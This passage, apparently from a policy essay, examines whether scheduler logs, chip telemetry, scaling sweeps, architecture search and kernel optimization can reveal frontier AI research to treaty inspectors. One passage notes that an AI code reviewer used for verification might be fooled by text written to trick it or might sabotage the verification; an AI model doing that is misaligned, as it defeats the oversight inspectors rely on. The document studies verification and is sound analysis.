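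Measurements can sometimes show which stage of building a model is under way, which is a weak clue to purpose. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, large training runs cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second and fine-tuning runs 0.3 to 0.7 times, so a run that cycles 0.5 to 0.7 times a second could be either. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, includes a record of GPU activity while one agent worked on six tasks. Pretraining kept all four of its GPUs steadily busy, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. When the task was to build a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, the agent barely used its GPU. The record covers only one run per task, so the differences could partly reflect how this agent happened to work. Still, a better harness can make an agent more capable, and chip measurements would show almost none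 of the work of building it. Some research, such as reinforcement learning rollouts, also runs as inference and would get the wrong label.

Size would be a better clue, because a retailer rarely needs thousands of chips. The scheduler's log has the chip count, but an outsider with only a power meter would have to estimate the amount of computation from the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this works badly. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and on where in memory the data sit, so a few energy-intensive operations can draw as much power as many operations that each use less energy. In the worst case on A100 chips, the power readings could not rule out extra work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure fell to about 6% under the strictest conditions they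 considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

No published study seems to have tried to classify a job's purpose from chip measurements. Kimpson and colleagues come closest when they describe a limitation in their work on building-level power. If a facility had permission to fine-tune models, their detector would detect the fine-tuning too, and the verifier would need other evidence to tell which run a cycle came from and how big the run was.

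Researchers could test whether chip telemetry distinguishes research jobs from product jobs by training a classifier on a few thousand jobs from a company that knew and would disclose each job's purpose. The classifier might well beat chance, because research jobs at a given company may be shorter than product jobs, crash more often or run on their own part of the cluster. (They may also come in sweeps, but the scheduler's log would show that without telemetry.) These patterns would be specific to that company, though, and could change as soon as it reorganized its teams. A regulator who wanted to use the classifier at a second company would have to collect new labels there, from people who might have a reason to mislabel the jobs.

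## Do scaling sweeps and repeated training runs point to research?

Chip sensor data covers one job at a time, but the scheduler's log covers all of a team's jobs, so it also shows how those jobs relate. For example, it might show twenty runs of one script at different settings, or a long training run that launches a batch of tests every few hours. Frontier developers produce two such patterns. In a scaling sweep, a team trains similar models at increasing sizes to predict how a method will behave in a much larger run. In an evaluation loop, a team repeatedly tests saved versions of a model and uses the scores to decide what to train next.

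Scaling sweeps and repeated training runs are both good signs that somebody is developing a model. They are weaker signs of frontier research, because product engineers also run series of similar jobs, test the results and start again. This ordinary repetition appears to be very common in published logs from large clusters, although the best of those logs are several years old.

### How a scaling sweep works

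Suppose the Heron team is deciding whether to use a new training recipe for Heron 2. Training Heron 2 with and without it would cost too much, so the team trains small models and extrapolates.

A scaling sweep begins with training runs of increasing size, for example four runs that each use twice the compute of the one before. Every run uses the same recipe: the model's structure, the data mixture, the optimizer, and the rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. The team records each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Then it fits a curve to the losses and uses the curve to predict the loss at the size planned for Heron 2.

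The usual curve is a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the team used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss, where A sets its scale and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

With α = 0.1, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 7%, since 2^(−0.1) is about 0.933. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. Because improvement along such a curve takes so much compute, a recipe with a slightly larger α can be very valuable.

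To find α, the team subtracts its estimate of L∞ from each loss and takes logarithms. The formula becomes log(L − L∞) = log A − α·log C, a straight line with slope −α. The table uses invented numbers for two recipes, both with L∞ = 2. The old recipe has A = 1 and α = 0.1, and the new one has A = 1.05 and α = 0.12. One unit of compute is the amount the smallest run used.

| Compute | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe |
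|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.050 |
| 2 | 2.933 | 2.966 |
| 4 | 2.871 | 2.889 |
| 8 | 2.812 | 2.818 |
| 8,192 (extrapolated) | 2.406 | 2.356 |

The new recipe is worse at all four sizes the team can test, but it is projected to be better at the size of Heron 2, where the old recipe would need almost four times the compute to match it. An engineer who compared the recipes at any one of the small sizes would have kept the old one. However, the last row is an extrapolation to about a thousand times the compute of the largest test, so a small error in the fitted slope could reverse the result.

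Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a sweep of this kind to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate across the sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best runs. The slopes differed, so the gap widened as the loss target got harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2017, the gap was about 77 times.

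The same experiment also tested four later changes to the Transformer, such as a different way of encoding word positions. Models with and without those changes improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so a test at one small size would have been enough to measure the benefit.

Mistakes in a sweep can affect the whole industry. According to Gundlach and colleagues, an influential scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had the wrong exponents, partly because their models were small. It led to advice that developers put relatively little of their extra compute into more training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with the Chinchilla rule, under which model size and training data grow in equal proportion.

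### What the scheduler would record

The table compares a scaling sweep by the Heron team with a sweep over learning rates. Both are fictional, and they use almost the same amount of compute.

| | Scaling sweep | Learning-rate sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 8 |
| Chips per job | 16, 32, 64 and 128 | 64 |
| Time per job | 6 hours | 6 hours for three jobs, 1 hour for five |
| Total | 1,440 GPU-hours | 1,472 GPU-hours |
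| Script and data | Same in every job | Same in every job |
| What the arguments change | Model size and amount of text | Learning rate |
| Exit status | All four finish | Three finish, and the engineer cancels five |
| Next large job | Same recipe, far more compute than any rung | Best learning rate, similar size |

All the jobs in the scaling sweep finish because the fit needs a final loss at every size. In the learning-rate sweep, the engineer only wants the best run, so she stops the others as soon as they fall behind. A reader of the log could use that difference to distinguish the two, but a careful scaling sweep also includes learning-rate sweeps, since the best learning rate changes with size. The log of a real scaling sweep would probably show both patterns.

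The ladder may also be hard to spot. The third rung used the same 64 chips and six hours as job 4418207, the tone-tuning job. The team could have run all four rungs on 64 chips, for 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours, and the chip count would have stayed the same. Model size and learning rate are in the launch arguments or a configuration file, which a cloud provider may not have.

It is also easy to mistake unrelated jobs for a scaling sweep, because chip counts often come in doublings anyway. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, found that users of four clusters at the Chinese AI company SenseTime mostly requested chips in powers of two. If one user submits three unrelated jobs on 8, 16 and 32 chips, the records look like a sweep.

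To recognize a sweep, a reader first has to work out which jobs belong together. Hu and colleagues grouped a user's jobs by how many single-character changes it takes to turn one job name into another, because similar names helped them predict how long a new job would run. By that measure, heron-ft-lr3e-5 and heron-ft-lr1e-5 are one change apart. The method would fail at Alibaba, whose platform generates a new name for every submission. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead tags each Alibaba task with a hash of its script, command-line arguments and data locations, so tasks with identical entries get the same tag.

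Such a tag identifies exact repeats, so a reader could use it to set routine jobs aside and then look for sweeps among the rest. This would misclassify some jobs. A nightly job whose data folder is named after the date would get a new tag every night, and if the fingerprint used only the script's name, a researcher could rewrite the script completely and keep the old tag.

### Ordinary reasons to climb a ladder of sizes

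A bank that wants a model to sort customer letters might fine-tune the small, medium and large versions of Heron on the same letters with the same script, test each one, and deploy the cheapest that was accurate enough. The log would contain a fixed training recipe, increasing model sizes and a test after every job. The engineers might even plot accuracy against cost.

The jobs that follow a scaling sweep are a better clue than the sweep itself. A bank using a sweep to pick a model size will choose one of the sizes it tried, while a lab that trusts its scaling curve will train a model far larger than any in the sweep. A sweep followed by a run hundreds of times larger, with the same script and data, is therefore worth asking about. But the large run may start months later, on another cluster and under another owner. If the method turns out to scale badly, there will be no large run, and the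 log of the failed frontier research will end much like the bank's.

Engineers also run scaling sweeps to measure speed. To find out whether a job would benefit from more chips, they run the same program on 8, 16 and 32 chips for a few minutes each. Hu and colleagues mention exploratory jobs that users spread over chosen numbers of machines to see how placement affected performance, although users specified the placement of only 0.15% of all jobs.

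Some genuine scaling sweeps are not frontier research either. The one by Gundlach and colleagues had every feature in the left-hand column except the large run at the end. Its largest model was very small by current standards, and half the comparison covered a design that flagship models no longer use. The researchers ran it to find out where past progress came from. It might still count as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, since a better understanding of scaling could help somebody build a better model.

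### Evaluation loops, retraining and restarts

While Heron 2 pretrains, a script tests its checkpoints every few hours, and the team compares the scores with those of earlier models. If programming scores lag, the team may change the data mixture and continue from the last checkpoint, or abandon the run and start another. The scheduler would log one very large job, groups of tiny jobs at regular intervals, and then another large job with a different configuration.

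Shanghai AI Laboratory worked in roughly this way in 2023, when it was developing language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion weights on two clusters named Seren and Kalos. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the lab's developers tested intermediate models during pretraining so they could adjust the configuration before training finished. They ran the tests in low-priority batches on spare chips. One programming test spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% checking whether the generated programs worked, so its chip did inference for only about half the job.

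Product teams also run training loops. Suppose a shop retrains its recommender every night on the latest clicks, tests the new version against the old one and puts it into service if it is no worse. Like a research loop, this is a training run followed by a test and a decision, but the code and settings stay the same from night to night while the data change, and the job starts on a timer. At Alibaba, new tasks surged at midnight and most of them were small, as one would expect if many ran on schedules. But the shop's engineers also try to improve the recommender, and then the code changes as well. The log of that work would resemble a small frontier lab's, except that the data set would contain clicks.

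Regression tests, which check that a change has not made a working product worse, produce similar bursts of short jobs. A company might run them whenever its engineers change the serving software, possibly with the same test sets it uses during pretraining. No training run follows if the tests pass, but if they fail, an engineer may retrain something, and the jobs then form a loop of testing and training.

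Restarts after hardware failures make large runs look more repetitive than they are. In the Shanghai clusters, faulty connections between chips ended 54 jobs that used 800 chips on average, and half of the jobs failed within about two and a half hours. Partly for this reason, fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day. When a large run is restarted after each failure, the resulting jobs look much like a series of unsuccessful experiments.

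The number of training steps completed would help to distinguish a restarted job from a new experiment. A restarted job resumes near the step where the last one stopped, with the same code and data, while a new experiment begins at step zero or changes a setting. Schedulers don't usually record steps, so the Shanghai researchers took them from the training program's own logs. Some cases would still be ambiguous. When a model's loss suddenly jumps and does not recover, developers go back to an earlier checkpoint, and if they also lower the learning rate before resuming, the new job is partly a repair and partly an experiment.

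### How common the ordinary versions are

Four large studies of cluster logs offer some evidence on this question. The oldest, *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019), examined Philly, a Microsoft service on which product groups trained models for tasks such as speech recognition. The others cover SenseTime's clusters (called Helios), Alibaba's machine learning platform (PAI) and the Shanghai lab.

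| Cluster | Period of the log | Repeated, failed or canceled work | Large jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | October to December 2017 | 30.7% of jobs killed by users or unsuccessful, using about 55% of GPU time | About 0.5% of jobs ran for more than a week | Jeon and colleagues |
| Helios | April to September 2020 | 37.6% of GPU jobs canceled or failed | Jobs on 8 or more chips: under 10% of jobs, about 60% of GPU time | Hu and colleagues |
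| PAI | July and August 2020 | About 65% of tasks ran at least 5 times | The largest job requested over 1,000 chips | Weng and colleagues |
| Kalos | March to August 2023 | Evaluation: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Pretraining: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time | *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* |

Philly is the clearest evidence that trial and error is a poor sign of research. Its users were building products, yet more than half of the GPU time went to jobs that failed or that users killed. Some of the repetition was automatic, because the scheduler retried failed jobs a fixed number of times.

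Hu and colleagues attribute part of the cancellation rate at SenseTime to a general habit in machine learning, in which users try several configurations, watch the early results and kill the weak ones. Others stop a job because the model is already good enough, so a canceled job may well be a success. The habit was strongest among large jobs, and users canceled roughly 70% of those on 64 chips or more. These percentages combine research and product groups. SenseTime gave each group its own section of a cluster, so the scheduler had a field that could help separate research from product work, at least until a research group began helping with a product.

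A rule that flagged every repeated job would have flagged most tasks on Alibaba's cluster. The recurring tasks included periodic training and scheduled batch inference. More than 6.7% of all tasks were for models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. About a quarter of the program instances in those tasks were training, and the rest were inference. Weng and colleagues had to examine some workloads by hand to learn this, because Alibaba's scheduler didn't record what the application was or whether it was training a model.

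Kalos was the only one of these clusters devoted to developing large language models. Its log contains a few enormous training jobs and thousands of tiny tests, as one would expect of a frontier lab's log. The researchers sorted jobs by stage of development, such as pretraining or evaluation, relying partly on job names and the division that ran them, and left some unclassified. Pretraining took 94% of GPU time, but whether it was capabilities research depends on how that term is defined.

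None of the four studies reports how often users ran scaling sweeps. All four groups released job logs, so a rough count should be possible. One could search the SenseTime log for similarly named jobs that a single user submitted close together at doubling sizes, and see how many came from groups that build products. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Some processed versions of the logs would not help, because they keep little more than times and chip counts, as *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) notes.

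The available evidence is also old. That December 2025 study tests a new scheduling method on the Philly, Helios and PAI logs, which date from 2017 and 2020. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses a newer log, but describes it as unrepresentative of industry. That log comes from a university cluster with many debugging runs and interactive sessions. Even the Shanghai log predates the growth of reinforcement learning for reasoning models and of AI agents that launch jobs themselves. Agents probably make ordinary trial and error more common, since they can submit more variants at any hour, but there are no public figures on this.

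### Whether size separates research from routine work

An inspector with limited time could examine only the large jobs and still cover most of the compute. In Kalos, jobs on 256 chips or more used over 96% of GPU time. This method would be very unlikely to miss the final training run of a frontier model, even though such runs differ a lot in size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, a figure some people doubt, and the comparable Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million. Even the smaller run is more than 7,000 times the size of job 4418207.

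DeepSeek's training run was smaller than Llama's, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits better methods for much of the difference. A size threshold set just below Llama's run would have missed a model of similar quality.

The research behind those methods often begins on little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, along with the capacity of the chips. From these totals he estimates that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, a figure Scher cites. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight P100s, a chip several generations older than the H100.

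Even if its chips reached only 30% of their peak speed, job 4418207 would have done about ten times as much arithmetic as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. A rule based on size would flag the support team's chatbot job and miss the research that introduced the Transformer, one of the most important inventions in the field.

Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used almost no compute. They do the same calculation more efficiently, so the researchers didn't need to train a model to the end. Some still needed many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training memory among chips, took the capacity of about 50 H100s but used a negligible amount of arithmetic. In a log, such a test would look like a large job that crashed soon after launch, and those are common. In the Shanghai clusters, 105 jobs stopped because a check in their own code failed. These jobs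 held 413 chips on average, and half lasted three minutes or less.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out a lot of work that a log would include, such as failed attempts, early exploration and many of the later tests at larger scale. Researchers therefore used more compute than his totals show, perhaps much more. His list also covers only pretraining methods in two families of open models, and closed labs may work differently.

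The later tests matter because some methods show their full value only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together improved efficiency less than tenfold at small sizes. In their extrapolation, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the improvement up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extended curves from models with at most 29 million weights to models thousands of times larger, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Still, the result fits what practitioners told Scher's sources, that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly and researchers need bigger runs to find out which ones.

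These findings are compatible with Barnett's. Researchers developed the Transformer on eight chips, and its advantage grew as others made it larger. An idea might therefore begin in jobs too small to notice, move to a series of medium-sized runs, and end in a flagship model too large to overlook. Job size is least useful for identifying research in the middle stage, where a regulator would most like to step in, because a run in a scaling sweep can use dozens or hundreds of chips, and so can fine-tuning for a product.

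Size may become a better guide if experiments keep growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, Barnett found that total compute grew about 2.5 times a year and hardware capacity about 2.1 times. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, which is large for any ordinary engineering team. But he also expects that researchers under a compute cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Inspecting every job above a certain size would give them a similar reason to do so.

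## Do architecture search and kernel optimization point to research?

A lot of frontier research starts in jobs too small for a size rule to catch, so an inspector who wanted to find it early would have to look at what the code does. Architecture search and kernel optimization seem like promising places to start. In architecture search, a team tries variants of a model's structure to find a better one. In kernel optimization, engineers rewrite kernels, the small programs that perform single operations on a chip, to make them faster.

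Reading the code helps much more with architecture search than with kernel optimization. A reviewer can at least ask whether a design is new, but training and serving share many kernels.

### How a team looks for a better architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the way information passes between them. The Heron team would mostly test changes to it through ablations. In each ablation, the team trains two small models on the same data with the same optimizer, one with the current design and one with a single component changed, and compares their losses.

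Suppose the changed part is attention, which lets each token use information from other tokens. Attention runs several "heads" in parallel, and each head normally computes its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which tokens matter and what to take from them. Each group of heads can instead share one set, which takes less memory and compute. The two designs' (fictional) configuration files would differ like this.

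| Field | Baseline | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | a41e | a41e |
| Layers | 24 | 24 |
| Width | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 16 |
| Sets of keys and values | 16 | 4 |
| Feed-forward size | 4,096 | 4,864 |
| Weights, without the vocabulary table | 302 million | 302 million |

In each baseline layer, attention has 4 × 1,024² weights, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has 8 × 1,024². Over 24 layers, the total is 302 million weights. Sharing the keys and values would cut this to 264 million, so the team widened the feed-forward part until the two models were the same size. Otherwise the variant might have performed worse only because it was smaller.

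The matching weight counts are weak evidence of research, since an engineer who only wanted a cheaper model would have kept the lower count. But shared keys and values are a published design that many companies use, and a product team testing whether it suits its own data could have launched the same pair of jobs.

Both runs have the same code version because the code already supported both designs. Adding a new component would have changed the version. But a different version label shows only that something changed. To see what changed, a reader needs the diff, the list of lines that differ between two versions.

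Ablations often come in rounds because small tests can mislead. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of how its researchers built a language model, warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes don't carry over to larger models. The team also restarted one training run after it had processed a trillion tokens. A single design decision could therefore appear in a log as several groups of jobs, weeks apart and at different sizes.

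### When a program does the searching

A program can also run the search, and AI models increasingly write the variants. One example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes edits, and the system compiles, runs and ranks the edited programs. It stores the best correct ones in a database and draws the next round's starting points from there.

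*AlphaEvolve* (2025), the paper that introduced the agent, mentions that researchers had already used similar loops to search for neural network architectures. If the Heron team did this, the log would show a chain of short training jobs with slightly different code, and each job's score would determine what ran next.

People use the same loop for work that has nothing to do with building AI models. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies it to the question of how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow as the matrices get larger. AlphaEvolve repeatedly edited a program that ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound on that growth rate. Each new version started from the best solution its parent had found. A reader with only the job log could easily mistake this for an architecture search on small models.

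Even the code can mislead a reviewer. In one experiment in the 2025 paper, AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications. It changed the program's optimizer, loss function and starting weights, and added noise to the gradients. A reviewer who saw only that diff might reasonably conclude that the work was on new training methods. The result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

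These loops are now an ordinary commercial product too. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the agent for searching very large sets of possible combinations, so a cloud provider may see such loops from a delivery company planning its routes.

### Ordinary work that changes a model's structure

Product teams change models all the time, mostly to make them smaller or cheaper to run.

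| Work | What differs between jobs | What happens to the number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | Share of weights removed | Falls in steps |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Size of the new model | Much lower than in the original |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | Bits per weight | Stays the same |
| Adapters (small add-on matrices, trained while the original weights stay fixed) | Size and position of the add-ons | Rises by a few percent |
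| Search for a model that fits a phone | Layers, width and type of operation | Stays under a limit |
| Adoption of a published design | One component, usually once | Depends on the design |

Counting the different structures would not separate these jobs from research. An adapter of rank 16 adds two thin matrices to a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, for 32,768 extra weights, or about 3%. An engineer who tries three ranks in four positions creates twelve different structures in an afternoon. The team testing its attention variant had only two, so the count would make the engineer's work look far more inventive.

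The phone search is the hardest case because it is real architecture search. The team may invent new operations and automate the whole process. Its scoring code is probably the best clue, since that code would measure the model's response time on a phone or its memory use. But frontier developers also want designs that run fast on their own chips, and an operation invented for phones could end up in a flagship model.

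Distillation is ambiguous for a different reason, because frontier developers use it too. The same script could train a retailer's small chatbot or a lab's next reasoning model on a larger model's outputs. The configuration would normally name both models, which would help a lot if the smaller one were labeled as an early version of Heron 2, but not if it were labeled "test-model-3".

### Asking whether the method is new

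In most of these cases, the useful question is whether the method is new. A product team that adopts a published attention design isn't advancing the frontier, even if its jobs look exactly like a lab's. A reviewer who judges by novelty can also ignore the reasons people give in job names and comments.

Scher suggests two ways to check code for signs of research. In the first, an AI would screen all the production and research code at organizations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps along with experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings that matter for compliance, such as code that implements a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the company's secrets. The second is a review of training code for new methods relevant to frontier AI, which could cover every run on a monitored cluster or only those above a certain size.

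For the Heron team's attention variant, the reviewer would read the configuration and the code it calls, recognize the design, shared keys and values, as a known method, and let it pass. If the team had written a kind of attention that appeared in no publication, the reviewer would ask whether it was relevant to frontier models, and it probably would be. A pruning method for phones might be new but irrelevant, though a reviewer would need good judgment to be sure.

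The second review would work even if it missed the original research. A covert project might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but training a frontier model with it takes far more compute, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore expects violators to want to use those clusters, where inspectors could recognize the new method in the training code. If he is right, inspectors could ignore small experiments and look for the method in large runs.

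Scher also names several weaknesses. To rely on the screening of company code, inspectors would need proof that the right review happened every time it should have. They would also need to trust the AI reviewer, which might lack the skill to recognize a new method, fall for text written to trick it, or sabotage the verification. The review of training runs covers only monitored chips, so it can't stop somebody from developing a method in a secret data center and training a model with it there.

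Scher is skeptical of using classifiers to detect restricted experiments from signals such as power draw, memory use and the user's organization, without inspecting the code. That might work for a ban on all new training, but he thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be much harder to enforce this way.

Companies already have some of the tools for automated review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. In a retrospective test, reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Such review is probably necessary, because a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

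A reviewer that looks for novelty would be harder to test than one that looks for bugs. A missed bug may eventually cause an outage, so Anthropic could go back through its incidents and count the bugs the reviewer would have caught. Overlooking a new training method causes no such failure, so to estimate how often that happened, inspectors would need a set of code changes that experts had already labeled as new or known. Nobody seems to have published one.

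The reviewer would also need a list of known methods, and it isn't obvious what should be on it. Published methods are easy to include, but one lab may have secretly used a method for two years that is new to everyone else. Companies want to keep their architectures secret, and even the AI Futures Project's publication rule for safety research would allow an exception for code that reveals a model's architecture. A treaty body could ask every company to deposit its existing methods on the day the rules began, but each company would then have a reason to deposit half-finished ideas so that they also counted as known.

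A more basic problem is that a method can be valuable without looking new in the code. The Chinchilla rule was a major advance in pretraining, but in a configuration file it would appear only as different numbers for model size and training data, so a reviewer looking for unfamiliar algorithms could miss it.

Anthropic says of its own work that big new ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A review that flags only novel work would not catch much of this. That may be acceptable for a treaty meant only to stop new algorithms from spreading, but a rule meant to slow model improvement would miss a large part of what drives it if it relied on the same review.

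### How engineers speed up a kernel

Kernel work starts with a profiler, a tool that times each operation while a model runs. Suppose the profiler shows that attention takes 30% of the time for one step of Heron. An engineer then looks for the cause. Often the processor is waiting for data, because a GPU has a small amount of fast memory and a much larger amount of slow memory, and loading from the slow memory takes time.

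Two common fixes are tiling and fusion. Tiling divides a large matrix multiplication into blocks that fit in fast memory. Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, so that the chip loads the data once instead of once per operation. The engineer rewrites the kernel, runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, checks that the outputs match, and times both repeatedly. The job log might contain thirty single-chip jobs of a few minutes or less, with file edits between them.

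New hardware can make kernel optimization necessary again. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, the standard fast kernel for attention, which came about five years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. FlashAttention's second version used the H100 47% less efficiently than the older A100, and the third version, written for the H100, was a different algorithm. A company that moves its customer service chatbot to new chips may need new kernels even if it isn't trying to improve the model.

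### Kernels that AI models write

KernelBench tests whether language models can do this work. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete model architectures. For each, a model receives ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, and has to produce a faster version. The test compares the two versions' outputs on five random inputs and times both. The score is

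fast_p = (number of tasks where the new code is correct and more than p times as fast) / (number of tasks)

A model that solves 8 of 10 tasks correctly but beats PyTorch on only 3 has a fast₀ of 80% and a fast₁ of 30%.

In February 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks on the first attempt. They did much better with feedback. DeepSeek-R1's fast₁ on the short sequences rose from 36% to 72% when it could revise its code over ten rounds, using error messages and profiler timings. One of the best kernels, which multiplied an ordinary matrix by a diagonal one, ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch by skipping the zeros off the diagonal.

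Later scores are much higher. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 with correct code on 98% of the complete architectures and faster code on 62%. No model beat 12% on those tasks in the original one-attempt test, though the newer result used a framework called Kernel-Smith, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Many groups now build systems for the same job. *KernelBrain* (2026) describes one that searches for faster kernels within a fixed budget, and refers to kernel-writing models from Meta and ByteDance. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists several more from the preceding months.

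KernelBench tasks specify only the forward pass, which training and inference share, and Ouyang and colleagues note that large models need kernels for both. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a log of work on one of these tasks whether the kernel was for training or inference.

*AlphaEvolve* shows the same agent working on both sides. On the training side, it optimized a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, its main family of language models. The researchers collected the matrix sizes used in practice and gave AlphaEvolve half of them. It wrote rules for dividing the matrices into tiles and timed each one on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The researchers then tested the winning rule on the other half, where it made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had designed. The new rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and the work took days instead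 of months.

AlphaEvolve sped up the FlashAttention kernel that a widely used model runs on GPUs to answer requests. It edited code that the compiler had already optimized. The researchers checked each change on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15% faster. The encryption project applied AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data using TPUs. Its log could show kernel optimization on AI chips even though the only AI model involved was the one proposing the edits.

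On a frontier training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, a 1% saving is about 308,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 800 times what the tone-tuning job 4418207 used. The benchmarks that led to the saving might use a tiny fraction of those 308,000 hours.

Anthropic reports larger gains from a test it runs every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement, so a 52x speedup is unlikely on a kernel that experts have already tuned. The sharp rise still suggests that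 much more code of this kind will appear in logs.

The test would itself be hard to classify. In the records, it would look like somebody speeding up a training program, which could be capabilities research, but the small model has no use outside the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a "Kernels task" in the company's internal AI research evaluation suite, alongside a task on training language models. So Anthropic treats writing kernels as evidence that a model can do AI research, although many people who write kernels for a living are making a product cheaper to run.

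### Where the saved time goes

A kernel that takes up a share f of each step and becomes s times as fast changes the time per step to

new time = (1 − f) + f/s

Suppose the attention kernel takes 30% of each step and an engineer doubles its speed. Then f = 0.3 and s = 2, so the new time is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, or 15% less. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 30%, because the rest of the step stays the same. By the same formula, if "23% faster" means s = 1.23, AlphaEvolve's kernel speedup cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the kernel took up only about 5% of that time.

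Suppose Heron's customers keep 10,000 chips busy and the saving applies to all their requests. The same requests would then need only 8,500 chips, freeing 1,500 that the company could use to serve more customers, rent out, or give to the team building Heron 2. In a day, 1,500 chips provide 36,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 94 jobs the size of job 4418207.

The engineer's records would be the same whatever the company did with the freed chips. They would show that she profiled, rewrote and timed a kernel, and she may truthfully have written "reduce serving cost" in the comment field. The company may decide how to use the chips a month later, in a meeting she doesn't attend. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, whether her work counts toward capabilities could depend on that decision.

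Work much further from AI could count too. AlphaEvolve also wrote a better rule for assigning ordinary computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Counting everything that frees computing power for research would bring in a good deal of data center maintenance, but counting none of it would leave out work that can add a lot to a company's research capacity.

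A faster kernel also speeds up the chips already used for research. If a company is limited to 1,000 research chips, and they spend 30% of their time in the same kernel, they can now do the work of about 1,176. The company still reports 1,000 chips and the same number of GPU-hours. A regulator who wanted to limit progress would have to adjust the cap for efficiency or measure the models' capabilities directly.

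### Clues in a kernel's code

A backward pass is the clearest sign that a kernel was meant for training, though the model could be a flagship or one that sorts a bank's letters. It is harder to tell whether a kernel without a backward pass was meant for training or serving, since training runs the forward pass too.

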